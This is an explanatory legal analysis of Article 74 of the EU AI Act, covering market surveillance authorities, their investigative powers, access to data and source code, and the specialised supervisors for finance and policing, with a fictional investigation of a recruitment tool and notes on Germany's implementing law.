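# Article 74 of the EU AI Act: market surveillance and enforcement of AI systems

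## What Article 74 does and the product-safety law behind it

Article 74 of the EU AI Act determines which public authority checks an artificial intelligence (AI) system once it is on the European Union market, and what powers that authority has. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. It bans some practices, attaches strict duties to others and leaves most AI systems almost unregulated. To enforce it, lawmakers used the existing law on toys, gas appliances and similar goods instead of creating a new inspectorate. Under that law, the Market Surveillance Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, 2019), national authorities inspect products on sale and can order their makers to correct, withdraw or recall them.

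Article 74 relies on a few defined terms, which appear in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the Act. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. For example, a company that writes a program for sorting job applications is its provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it to sort applicants is a deployer. *Operator* covers both, as well as importers, distributors, authorised representatives and manufacturers who sell an AI system with their own product.

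An AI system can be *high-risk* if it is a product, or the safety component of one, and a product law listed in Annex I requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. It can also be high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and border control. A *market surveillance authority* is a national authority that carries out the activities in the Market Surveillance Regulation, a definition that is not specific to AI.

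### How an AI system becomes a product

Article 74(1) applies the Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems. For the purposes of that regulation, "product" includes every AI system within the scope of the AI Act, and "economic operator" includes every operator in Article 2(1) of the Act. The July 2026 amendments did not change the article's 2024 wording, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 74*.

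Both instructions close gaps. The Market Surveillance Regulation defines a "product presenting a risk" but not a "product", and the authorities' power to demand technical information mentions software only as "embedded software", meaning software inside a device. The provider of a recruitment tool that customers open in a web browser could have argued that it sold a service, not a product. Paragraph 1 rules out that argument, as the legal scholars Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) point out in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union*. The AI Act also adapts the definition of a recall. For ordinary goods, a recall means getting the product back from the end user. A web service can't be sent back, so the recall of an AI system can also mean taking it out of service or disabling its use.

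The second instruction brings in deployers. An economic operator in the ordinary sense is a manufacturer, an importer, a distributor or anyone else with duties related to making a product, supplying it or putting it into service. The supermarket chain is none of these; in product law it is a "professional end user". But it has duties under the AI Act, and some infringements consist only of using a system. Since 2 December 2026, for instance, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that produces such images with a lawful, general image generator breaks the ban itself, even if the generator's provider has taken every reasonable precaution. An authority with power only over manufacturers could not act against that company.

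The Market Surveillance Regulation does not fit the AI Act perfectly. Article 4 of the Regulation sets duties such as having conformity documents ready and giving contact details on the product, but it applies only to products under the laws it lists, and the AI Act did not amend the list to include itself. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou's view that all AI Act operators now also carry these duties is therefore doubtful. The general duty to cooperate in Article 7 concerns products that the operator has itself made available on the market, so it fits deployers poorly, since they have not done this. The authorities' powers of investigation have neither limit. They apply to economic operators as such, and so to deployers.

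The Market Surveillance Regulation applies except where the AI Act has a more specific rule. Under the Regulation, if an authority in one member state decides that a product breaks the rules, authorities in the others must presume the same unless one of them has investigated and concluded the opposite. They may also use each other's evidence without further formality. These may be among the more useful provisions that Article 74 makes applicable to AI systems, since a provider can release software in 27 countries at once.

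The authorities' powers also extend beyond high-risk systems. According to Recital 156, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, authorities may take measures against any AI system that presents a risk, although most systems have no specific requirements to meet. "Risk" in the Market Surveillance Regulation includes harm to other public interests that the applicable law protects, as well as physical danger, and the AI Act's stated aims include protecting fundamental rights. Authorities can therefore act against a chatbot that endangers its users, even if no annex mentions it. The Act does not cover a few categories, including systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and systems developed solely for scientific research.

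### Medical devices, machinery and the sector authorities

When AI is part of a product that already has its own safety law, the authority that enforces that law normally enforces the AI Act as well. For example, software that looks for tumours in medical scans may count as a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. If it does, Article 74(3) applies because medical-device law is listed in Section A of Annex I, and the manufacturer deals with the medical-device authority for both laws.

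Paragraph 4 defers to sectoral law on procedure, as paragraph 3 does on the choice of authority. The AI Act's own procedures for systems that present a risk or break the rules, in Articles 79 to 83, do not apply where the sector's law already has procedures with the same objective and an equivalent level of protection. Medical devices are a natural candidate because their surveillance rules are unusually detailed. A recital of the Market Surveillance Regulation, excerpted in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1020*, names them as a field where the specific rules displace the general ones. But Article 74 does not specify who judges equivalence. Medical-device law is meant for failures such as a missed tumour, so equivalence is easy to accept in that case. It is harder to accept for software that works worse on patients of one ethnic group, if the objection is to discrimination as well as safety.

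Member states may depart from the rule by naming another authority "in appropriate circumstances", provided that authority coordinates with the sector authority. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found nothing in the articles or recitals that explains when circumstances are appropriate, so in practice governments can decide for themselves.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. Only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 74 is not one of them. An AI system that stops an industrial robot when a worker comes too close therefore falls to the machinery authorities under machinery law. The Commission must write requirements matching those of the AI Act into that law, to apply by 2 August 2028.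 The purpose of the change was to remove overlapping requirements, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament had wanted to move every Section A law. That would have left Article 74(3) with nothing to apply to. Eleven laws stayed in Section A, including those on medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. Some AI Act duties may cease to apply there too, because the Commission is to specify by 2 August 2027 where sector law already protects people at least as well. The medical-device authority will keep its role but may have fewer AI Act duties to check.

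### What an authority can enforce, and from when

Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026. Many of the duties that it exists to enforce have not begun.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; measures to support staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on national authorities and penalties; duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
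| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, including Article 74 and the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

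The Digital Omnibus set the last two dates, which were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union said it changed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were not in place. The Commission had proposed a date that would depend on when it found the standards ready, but Cuatrecasas notes that Parliament and Council both insisted on fixed dates.

In December 2026, an authority can act against prohibited practices, such as emotion recognition in the workplace and the exploitation of vulnerable people. These practices had been unlawful for eighteen months before Article 74 began to apply. The authority can also enforce the transparency duties, which apply to many ordinary businesses. Providers must tell people that they are talking to a machine and must mark generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and inform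 people about emotion recognition. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, stresses that a company that puts its own brand on a chatbot can be a provider under these duties. The authority can also enforce the AI literacy duty, though since July this duty requires only measures to support staff knowledge, not a guaranteed level of it. Finally, the authority has a residual power over any system that presents a risk.

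The postponed part of the Act contains both the duties for high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so on a strict reading no system has that status yet. This affects several of the powers in Article 74. The right to see a provider's training data covers only high-risk systems. Access to source code requires that the authority need it to assess conformity with the high-risk requirements, which do not apply until December 2027. The assignments to medical-device authorities, financial supervisors and data protection authorities also depend on a system being high-risk. An authority that suspects a prohibited practice today therefore has to work with the general powers of the Market Surveillance Regulation.

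Even after 2027, the high-risk duties will take effect gradually. Apart from the prohibitions, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One unit on the market by then is enough for this exemption, so a provider that lawfully sells a first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 may keep selling the tool unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

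A member state must name its authorities before anyone there can use the powers in Article 74. The deadline was 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. When the think tank updated the timeline, after the Omnibus appeared in late July 2026, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a single point of contact, the authority through which others reach a country's AI Act enforcers. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so provisionally. Data Protection Report expected countries to still be naming authorities for months or years.

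### Is product law the right model?

The Commission leaned towards treating AI as a product in a 2020 White Paper, before it proposed the Act. In the consultation that followed, 62% of respondents favoured checks both before and after a system reaches the market, though they did not necessarily want product-safety inspectors to carry them out. The Commission's 2021 proposal had two separate articles, Article 63 on the authorities and Article 64 on their access to data and documentation. Parliament wanted to keep them separate. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou explain that the Council moved the access powers into the article on authorities, which became Article 74. What remained of Article 64 became Article 77, on bodies that protect fundamental rights.

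The main argument for the model is efficiency. Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who analysed the draft in 2021, observed that it built on existing authorities and procedures, which could save resources. This is convincing for the tumour software, because the inspectors already know the manufacturers, the hospitals and what a dangerous device looks like, and need to learn only the AI. It is less convincing for Annex III. Before the Act, member states seldom used market surveillance authorities to enforce the law on AI systems, and many providers of recruitment or credit software had never dealt with product-safety law, so both inspectors and companies have to start largely from scratch.

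Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, raised the main objection in 2022 when she argued that authorities whose legal framework rests on product safety might take an "oversimplified view" of how AI systems work. A gas boiler that passes its laboratory test will behave in much the same way in a kitchen, but a recruitment tool may behave acceptably with one employer's applicants and badly with another's, and a check on a sample would not necessarily show this.

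Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou also point out that market surveillance authorities set priorities by risk, looking first at the likelihood and severity of harm, while bodies that protect fundamental rights do not work this way. An applicant whom a program rejects because of her sex has been wronged whether or not the fault is common. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou suggest that authorities could reconcile the two approaches by treating a possible interference with fundamental rights as itself a reason to use their strongest powers, though Article 74 does not oblige them to do so.

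The best reply to both objections is that lawmakers saw the problem and gave the hardest cases to specialist authorities. Financial supervisors check high-risk AI in financial services, and data protection authorities, or bodies with the same guarantees of independence, check it in policing, border control and the courts. These authorities have knowledge that a product inspector lacks. But the reply covers only those fields. Article 74 names no specialist for recruitment, education and most welfare benefits, although a faulty system there is more likely to violate someone's rights than to injure anyone. Expertise in these fields has to come from whichever authority the member state has chosen, or from equality and data protection bodies. Those bodies can obtain the AI Act documentation they need from the chosen authority, and since July 2026 they and the authority have had a duty to cooperate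 with each other.

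## A recruitment tool under investigation: from documents to source code

The following case is fictional. In January 2028, a company with 40 employees and yearly sales of €8 million starts selling a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. The company trained the scoring model itself, on its customers' past hiring decisions. Employers use the tool in a web browser and mostly interview the applicants with the highest scores. The tool reached the market after 2 December 2027, so the high-risk duties apply to it in full. An ordinary national market surveillance authority supervises the company. By spring, the authority suspects that the tool rejects older applicants.

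### What can start an inquiry

The suspicion might come from a complaint. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the authority. A 58-year-old bookkeeper whom nine employers have rejected could do so, and so could her trade union. Article 86 can help her collect evidence, because an employer that bases a decision on the tool's score must explain to her, if she asks, what part the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. The authority must take her complaint into account, but the Act does not oblige it to investigate. The legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act contains no private right of action, so she would have to sue under other law, such as the ban on age discrimination.

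The company may also have to report itself. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The company must report as soon as it establishes that its tool probably caused the breach, and at most 15 days after it learns of the incident. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Until the company has informed the authority, it may not alter the tool in a way that could obscure the cause. This duty will probably produce few reports of discrimination, because a pattern in rejections, unlike a death, is easy to miss until someone counts them.

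Finally, the authority can look for suspicious systems itself. Article 80(8) allows it to run checks using an EU database in which providers register the systems listed in Annex III, including those they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. An inspector could search the database for recruitment tools whose providers claim the exemption, and start with those companies.

### Inspections, samples and "remote" checks

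Each member state must give its authorities at least the powers in Article 14(4) of the Market Surveillance Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024, consolidated version).

| Power in Article 14(4) | Possible use in this case |
|---|---|
| (a) Demand documents, data and technical information, including access to embedded software | The company's test results; employers' records of scores and rejections |
| (b), (c) Demand information on the supply chain and on the ownership of websites | A list of the employers that use the tool |
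| (d), (e) Inspect without warning; enter business premises | A visit to the company's office |
| (f) Open an investigation on its own initiative | An inquiry without any complaint |
| (g), (h) Require correction; failing that, restrict, withdraw or recall the product | An order to repair the scoring, then a ban |
| (i) Impose penalties | A fine |
| (j) Acquire samples, also under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer them | A subscription in the name of an invented employer |
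| (k) Against a serious risk, if nothing else works: order the removal of online content or a warning, then the blocking of the site | Blocking the tool's website |

A member state may require the authority to get a court's approval before using a power, and any use must be proportionate to the harm. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that authorities may ask third parties to block application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other programs use an AI system. A ban could then also affect a job portal that automatically sends its applications to the tool.

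The power to use a cover identity may be the most useful one here. The authority could register as an employer, advertise for an accountant and submit 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent age. The company would not know about the test, so it could not prepare a special version of the tool. But such pairs are hard to write. Someone who graduated in 1992 normally has more experience than someone who graduated in 2014. If both CVs show the same ten years of work, the older applicant has an unexplained gap, and a lower score might reflect that gap rather than age.

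Article 74(5) allows authorities to use the powers in points (d) and (j), on inspections and samples, "remotely, as appropriate". In its June 2023 amendments, Parliament had proposed remote inspections of high-risk systems, but the final provision covers all AI systems. The Act does not explain "remotely". Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou tentatively take it to mean that the authority need not be in the same country as the company. A narrower reading is that the inspector need not be on the company's premises. The rules on inspections by the AI Office, which the Digital Omnibus added in 2026, support this reading because they contrast "remote" with "on-site".

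The two readings differ if the company and its servers are in another member state. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, an authority that cannot get the information it needs in that situation asks its counterpart abroad, which has 30 days to supply it. Remote inspections across borders would make much of this procedure unnecessary, and lawmakers who intended that would probably have been more explicit. Under either reading, paragraph 5 does not extend to point (e), on entering premises, and it is hard to interpret it as allowing an authority to break into a company's servers. An unannounced remote inspection therefore needs a login that the authority already has, for example from its cover subscription.

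### The documents and the data

Article 74(12) entitles the authority to full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets used to develop it. These are the training data the model learned from, the validation data the developers used to tune it, and the testing data they used to check the result. Only providers have to give this access, so the authority has to use its general powers to get the employers' own records.

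Suppose that, according to the documentation, the tool deletes dates of birth before it scores an application. The training data consist of 200,000 old applications, and only 3% of the people hired were over 50. The model may still have learned to score younger applicants higher by using indirect signs of age, such as skills in software that hardly anyone uses now. The data governance requirements for high-risk systems oblige the company to examine its data for bias. If it never did, the authority has found an infringement before testing the tool.

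Paragraph 12 mentions APIs only as a way to reach the documents and data. It does not mention the model or expressly let the authority run new CVs through the tool. If sampling is impractical, the authority can analyse past decisions. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this that needs no extra queries to the system. The method estimates how much each known fact about an application should change a prediction of the system's output. It learns these values from recorded decisions while hiding random selections of the facts. SHAP and LIME, the most common techniques for explaining an AI system's decisions, instead change the input slightly many times and record how the output changes, which by default takes 500 and 5,000 extra queries per decision, respectively.

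The method can also include facts that the system never received, so the authority could add each applicant's age to the records and see whether it helps predict the score. Rawal and colleagues tried the method on a CV filter built on an OpenAI model. In the examples they print, race, gender and political preferences mattered relatively little. If age did help predict the score, that correlation would not prove discrimination, since older applicants might, for instance, more often lack a recent certificate. But it would help an inspector decide what to investigate next.

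Few ordinary authorities have staff who can do such work. Article 84 therefore provides for EU testing support structures that give authorities technical advice. A body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can ask the authority to organise a test if the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were violated.

### A source-code request that fails and one that succeeds

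Under Article 74(13), the authority can access a high-risk system's source code only if it makes a reasoned request and two conditions are met. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system conforms to the high-risk requirements, and tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

Suppose the authority demands the complete source code a week after the bookkeeper's complaint, "to establish whether the tool discriminates". The company can refuse, because the authority has tested nothing and has not named a requirement that it cannot assess without the code. This holds even if the suspicion is serious, because paragraph 13 has no exception for urgent cases.

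Four months later, the authority asks again. It has now run its paired CVs through the tool as configured by eight employers. Older applicants scored lower than younger ones with three of the configurations and equally well with the other five. The training data cannot explain the difference, because all eight use the same model, and the documentation describes no setting that could. The company blames the employers, who deny having changed anything. The authority asks only for the code that handles dates and employers' settings, lists its tests, and explains that it cannot otherwise judge whether the documentation is accurate and whether the company's risk management dealt with the fault. This request should succeed. The code contains a rule against "overqualified" applicants that deducts 15 points for more than 25 years of experience. The company had switched it on for three customers.

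Parliament's version would have made the second request harder. It required that other methods "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient". The final text uses "or" instead of "and", so the authority does not have to try every possible test if those it has run have not settled the question.

A request for source code can also fail because the other evidence is already strong. If older applicants had scored much lower with all eight configurations, and the company had no record of any check for bias, the authority could have established an infringement without the code, so access would not have been necessary. In practice, paragraph 13 is for cases in which tests indicate a possible infringement but are not enough to establish it or rule it out.

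If the company resists and the authority issues a formal order, Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation applies. The authority must state the exact grounds for the order, tell the company how to challenge it, and give the company at least ten working days to comment beforehand, except in urgent cases.

### Does "source code" include the trained model?

In the example, a programmer had written the rule that caused the fault. If the model had learned to penalise age by itself, the source code would probably not show it, because the code that runs a model looks the same whatever the model has learned. The learning is stored in the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It therefore matters whether paragraph 13 covers weights, but the Act does not define "source code".

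The drafting history suggests that "source code" does not cover trained models. The Commission's 2021 proposal referred to the source code. Parliament replaced this with access to "the training and trained models", including their relevant parameters. The draft text in KEI's *New EU AI legislation* shows that Parliament wanted the same access for the outside bodies that assess some systems before sale. The final version of paragraph 13 kept Parliament's idea that authorities must try other methods first, but returned to the Commission's term. The paragraph's purpose supports the opposite reading, because it is a last resort for assessing conformity and fails at that if it leaves out the part of the system that produces the scores. But the history seems the stronger argument, because lawmakers had Parliament's wording available and still chose "source code", so they probably did not think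 the two were the same.

The narrow reading may help the authority. If weights are not source code, the two conditions in paragraph 13 do not apply to them, and the authority can request them under point (a) of Article 14(4), which covers data on the technical aspects of a product and requires only that the request be relevant and proportionate. A company that wants to keep its weights secret might therefore argue that they are source code. If the tool ran on another company's general-purpose model, the authority could ask the AI Office for information about that model.

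Paragraph 13 may restrict powers that authorities already had. Point (a) lets them access embedded software if they need it to assess compliance, and does not require them to try other methods first. Recital 156 supports keeping this route open, because it gives authorities all the powers in both the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation. Paragraph 12 also applies "without prejudice" to the Market Surveillance Regulation. However, paragraph 13 lacks that phrase and allows access "only" under its conditions, which would achieve little if an authority could get the same code by citing point (a). Paragraph 13, as the more specific rule, should therefore prevail when an authority demands the source code of a high-risk system. Oddly, this gives an ordinary shopping chatbot less protection than a recruitment tool, because paragraph 13 does not apply to the chatbot.

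Reverse engineering requires nothing from the provider, because the authority does the work itself. Nothing in paragraph 13 suggests that lawmakers wanted to limit it. But it is of little use against a web service, since the authority has no copy to take apart. The authority can train a second model to imitate the tool and study that instead, but Rawal and colleagues found that the explanation changes with the choice of imitation, so the company could dispute the result.

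### Trade secrets, deleted data and public secrecy

During the negotiations, large technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, objected that access to data and code would endanger trade secrets. To address this concern, Article 78 of the final Act imposes a duty of confidentiality, which Article 74(14) repeats. Authorities must protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. They may request only data they strictly need, must secure what they receive, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These rules deal well with officials who might pass code to a competitor, but less well with theft, because an authority that stores the code of every company it investigates becomes a target. It could reduce this risk by reading the code on the company's own computers, since Article 74(13) requires the company to give access to the code but not to hand over a copy.

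Some EU trade agreements also restrict government demands for source code, and their exemptions for regulators vary. Article 74(13) itself makes no exception for foreign providers.

Another objection is that the data may no longer exist. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou report that in 2021 Martin Ebers and other legal scholars called access to data sets potentially "unworkable" for this reason, and warned that keeping the data could conflict with data protection law, which requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need. The objection is serious for a recruitment tool because its training data are people's CVs. Paragraph 12 grants access to data sets but does not order providers to keep them, so a company that lawfully deleted the CVs after training cannot provide them. Without the data, the authority's tests are more likely to prove insufficient, which brings the authority closer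 to gaining access to the source code.

Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou criticise the vague limits on these powers. Paragraph 12 grants access "where relevant" and as far as "necessary", and allows remote access "where appropriate", but the Act gives no examples of when these conditions are met. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a rule for every kind of high-risk system, and the authority would have to act proportionately anyway. But the vagueness also lets a company dispute each request, which favours companies that can afford to do so.

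Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada raised the opposite concern in 2023. They welcomed the new powers as a step towards real transparency, because authorities no longer have to rely on what companies choose to disclose. But they feared that confidentiality would keep the findings from the public and leave civil society unable to act on them. Article 17 of the Market Surveillance Regulation partly addresses this by requiring authorities to publish information relevant to protecting end users. The end users of a recruitment tool are employers, though. The bookkeeper never used it, so she might learn of the investigation only if it ended in a ban, which the authority must make public.

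### Correction, ban and fines

Discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, so the authority follows the procedure in Article 79, which the European Commission's *Article 79* summarises. The authority evaluates the tool against the whole Act, in cooperation with the equality body, and orders a correction if it finds an infringement. The evaluation has no deadline, but the later steps are faster, as these dates for the fictional case show (ignoring public holidays).

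| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 September 2028 | The authority sends the company its findings and allows ten working days for comments |
| 19 September 2028 | It orders the company to correct the tool within 15 working days, the maximum |
| 10 October 2028 | The period ends, and the company has not complied |
| 11 October 2028 | The authority provisionally bans the tool in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states |
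| 11 January 2029 | The three months for objections end; if there are none, the ban counts as justified and the other authorities must act too |
| 11 April 2029 | If there was an objection, the Commission must have decided by now, six months after the notification |

If the Commission finds the ban justified, every member state must take similar measures. If it finds the ban unjustified, the authority must lift it. For a prohibited practice, such as emotion recognition at work, objections are due within 30 days and the decision within 60 days, so the last two dates would be 10 November and 10 December 2028.

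A company can switch off a rule about overqualified applicants within fifteen working days, but it probably can't retrain a biased model, test it and rewrite its documentation in that time. It may have to take the tool off the market while it works on the model.

The authority can also impose a fine under Article 99, within the rules of its member state. The maximum for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the *lower* figure applies, so this company risks at most €240,000. A company with sales of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined by up to €7.5 million or 1%, which for this company means €80,000. For prohibited practices the limits are €35 million and 7%. In setting the amount, the authority considers how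 many people the infringement affected, whether it was intentional and how well the company cooperated, among other things.

The authority may not need to prove discrimination. Under Article 83, it can act on formal faults alone, such as missing technical documentation, EU database registration or CE marking, the mark a provider uses to declare that its product conforms to EU law. If the company does not fix the fault, the authority can restrict the tool or have it withdrawn.

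The company might instead have declared that its tool was not high-risk, perhaps because it only sorts applications and leaves the choice to a recruiter. The authority then reviews the classification under Article 80 and, if it disagrees, orders the company to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline the authority sets. The company faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the tool to avoid the requirements. While the classification is in dispute, the company can argue that paragraphs 12 and 13 do not apply to it yet, so the authority would do well to base its requests on the Market Surveillance Regulation.

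The tool may also meet every requirement and still harm people. For example, the company may have tested carefully for bias by age and sex, but the tool may give low scores to people who stopped work for some years to care for a relative. Under Article 82, the authority can require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority must first consult the body that protects fundamental rights, and the Commission then decides whether the measure is justified. The company has to make the changes in every copy it has supplied in the EU. Since the company has not infringed the Act, the authority has no ground to fine it unless it disobeys.

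## A bank, a police force and an EU agency: the special authorities

The company behind the recruitment tool dealt with an ordinary market surveillance authority. Paragraphs 6 to 9 of Article 74 name special authorities for financial institutions, for police, border authorities and courts, and for EU institutions. Member states have some freedom in applying these paragraphs, and Germany debated its choices at length. Its implementing law entered into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU deadline for naming authorities. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the Bundestag voted on the law on 11 June and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, consented on 10 July.

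Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the market surveillance authority wherever the law names no other. The agency, which regulates energy and telecommunications, is also Germany's single point of contact and complaints office, as it announced on the day the law took effect (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

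### A bank's credit model

When a bank uses an AI model to predict whether loan applicants will repay, the use is high-risk unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Article 74(6) assigns such a system to the authority that already supervises the bank, as long as the use is "in direct connection" with the bank's financial services. Lending is such a service, so in Germany the authority is BaFin, the federal financial supervisor.

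The reason, according to Recital 158, is that EU financial law already has rules on how banks must govern themselves and manage risk, including when they use AI. A single authority can apply both those rules and the AI Act, and build AI checks into its regular supervision. The Act also lets banks meet some of its quality management and monitoring duties by following banking law. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates national bank supervisors, compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions.

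BaFin took over the surveillance of financial-sector AI on 29 July 2026, as PwC Deutschland's *KI-Systeme des Finanzsektors werden ab sofort überwacht* (2026) reported. The German law makes it responsible for all AI systems directly connected with regulated financial activity, not only high-risk ones. BaFin can therefore already enforce the prohibitions and transparency duties against banks, although the high-risk duties for credit models do not apply until December 2027.

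The Act does not define "direct connection", and Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou see two possible readings. Recital 158 refers to AI systems "provided or used by regulated and supervised financial institutions", which suggests that the financial supervisor oversees every AI system in a bank. The wording of paragraph 6 suggests that the activity matters as well as the institution. Under that reading, the ordinary market surveillance authority would still oversee a system that controls the temperature of a bank's computers.

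The difference matters if the bank also screens job applicants with AI. On the broad reading, BaFin would have to investigate whether the screening tool rejects older people. The Bundesrat and the federal government disagreed about such cases in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). The Bundesrat wanted to delete the word "direct" from the German law. It pointed out that recital 158 bases the supervisor's role on risk management and internal governance, which include a bank's staffing, and it feared that two authorities would supervise AI in the same bank. The government refused, replying that recruitment has little to do with BaFin's mandate and that BaFin would have to build expertise far outside finance.

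The government has the better argument. On the broad reading, the words "in direct connection" would add nothing, and a recital cannot override the article it explains. On the narrow reading, the same authority is also responsible whether a job applicant applies to a bank or a supermarket, but the bank must sort its systems between two authorities. The government expects it to be obvious which authority is responsible in the vast majority of cases, but it is not obvious for a model that the bank uses only for internal risk management.

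Supervision is harder to assign when a bank's credit scores come from a company that is not a financial institution. If the bank licenses the company's model and runs it for lending, BaFin supervises that use. But paragraph 6 applies only "in so far as" there is a direct connection with the institution's services, so the ordinary authority, the Federal Network Agency, probably still supervises the company's duties as a provider. BaFin could then find that the model is biased and still need the Federal Network Agency to make the company repair it. One could also read paragraph 6 as giving BaFin supervision of the whole system, because it begins with systems that financial institutions "use".

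If a credit bureau runs the model and sends the bank only a score, the bank may not be using an AI system. Credit bureaus are not among the 25 types of firm on BaFin's list, so the Federal Network Agency would be responsible. The broad reading leads to the same result because it also requires a regulated institution. The authority responsible for a rejected borrower's case can therefore depend on whether the bank or the bureau runs the model.

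Recital 158 names six EU financial laws, including those on bank capital, consumer credit, mortgages and insurance, but Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou note that it is unclear whether the list is complete. Germany treated it as incomplete. BaFin's list includes payment firms and crypto-asset service providers, and the government deliberately added firms regulated only by national law.

Article 74(7) lets a member state choose a different authority, on the same vague terms that paragraph 3 sets for regulated products. The German government said in the explanatory memorandum to its bill that it would not use this option, but Parliament later assigned insurance brokers, mortgage brokers and some other intermediaries to the Federal Network Agency. Recital 158 expressly mentions insurance intermediaries, so Germany seems to have used the option for them. The association of German chambers of commerce,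 DIHK (2026), had complained in April that the division of authorities was partly opaque and that the draft provision on other financial supervisors was misleading.

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, but the Act gives it no market surveillance tasks. BaFin therefore checks the credit models of those banks too. Under paragraph 7, national authorities "should report, without delay" to the ECB anything that may matter for its supervision of banks' financial soundness. For example, if BaFin found that a model consistently underestimated defaults among the self-employed, the ECB would want to know whether the bank held enough capital. Articles of a regulation normally use "shall", so "should" leaves some doubt about whether the report is compulsory.

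### A police face search

Suppose a police force searches its photo database for the face of a burglar filmed by a security camera. This is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Point 1 of Annex III lists it as high-risk, together with emotion recognition and systems that use biometric data to infer sensitive characteristics, such as ethnic origin, and sort people by them.

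Article 74(8) requires a special authority for these systems only if they serve law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy. Law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, and it also covers work that a private company does on behalf of the police. The table applies the rule to several uses, assuming they are otherwise lawful.

| Use | Does Article 74(8) apply? | Authority in Germany |
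|---|---|---|
| A state police force searches for a burglar's face | Yes | An authority under state law |
| The Federal Police use emotion recognition on travellers at an airport | Yes | Independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency |
| A football club searches for banned fans, for its own purposes | No | Federal Network Agency |
| A shop uses emotion recognition on its customers | No | Federal Network Agency |
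| A Federal Police border gate compares a traveller's face with her passport | No, because confirming a claimed identity is not high-risk | Federal Network Agency |

Paragraph 8 covers everything in points 6, 7 and 8 of Annex III. Point 6 concerns law enforcement and includes systems that assess the reliability of evidence. Point 7 concerns migration, asylum and borders, and includes software that helps officials examine asylum applications. Point 8 covers systems that help judges research facts and law, and also systems for influencing elections. Private companies may well supply and use the election systems, so a company that sells software for influencing voters comes under the same kind of market surveillance authority as a police force.

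For all these systems, a member state must choose a data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions. The Commission's 2021 proposal would also have allowed the bodies that already supervise the police and border authorities. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou report that Parliament and Council both removed that option.

Paragraph 8 is less clear about prohibited practices, because it mentions only high-risk systems. A police force that builds a face database by scraping pictures from the internet breaks a prohibition, but its system may not be on the high-risk list. The German chamber for police AI is likewise responsible only for high-risk systems. According to the government's explanation, market surveillance under the law includes the prohibitions. But as the law is worded, the ordinary part of the Federal Network Agency would enforce them against federal police,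 while the most independent authority would handle the less serious infringements.

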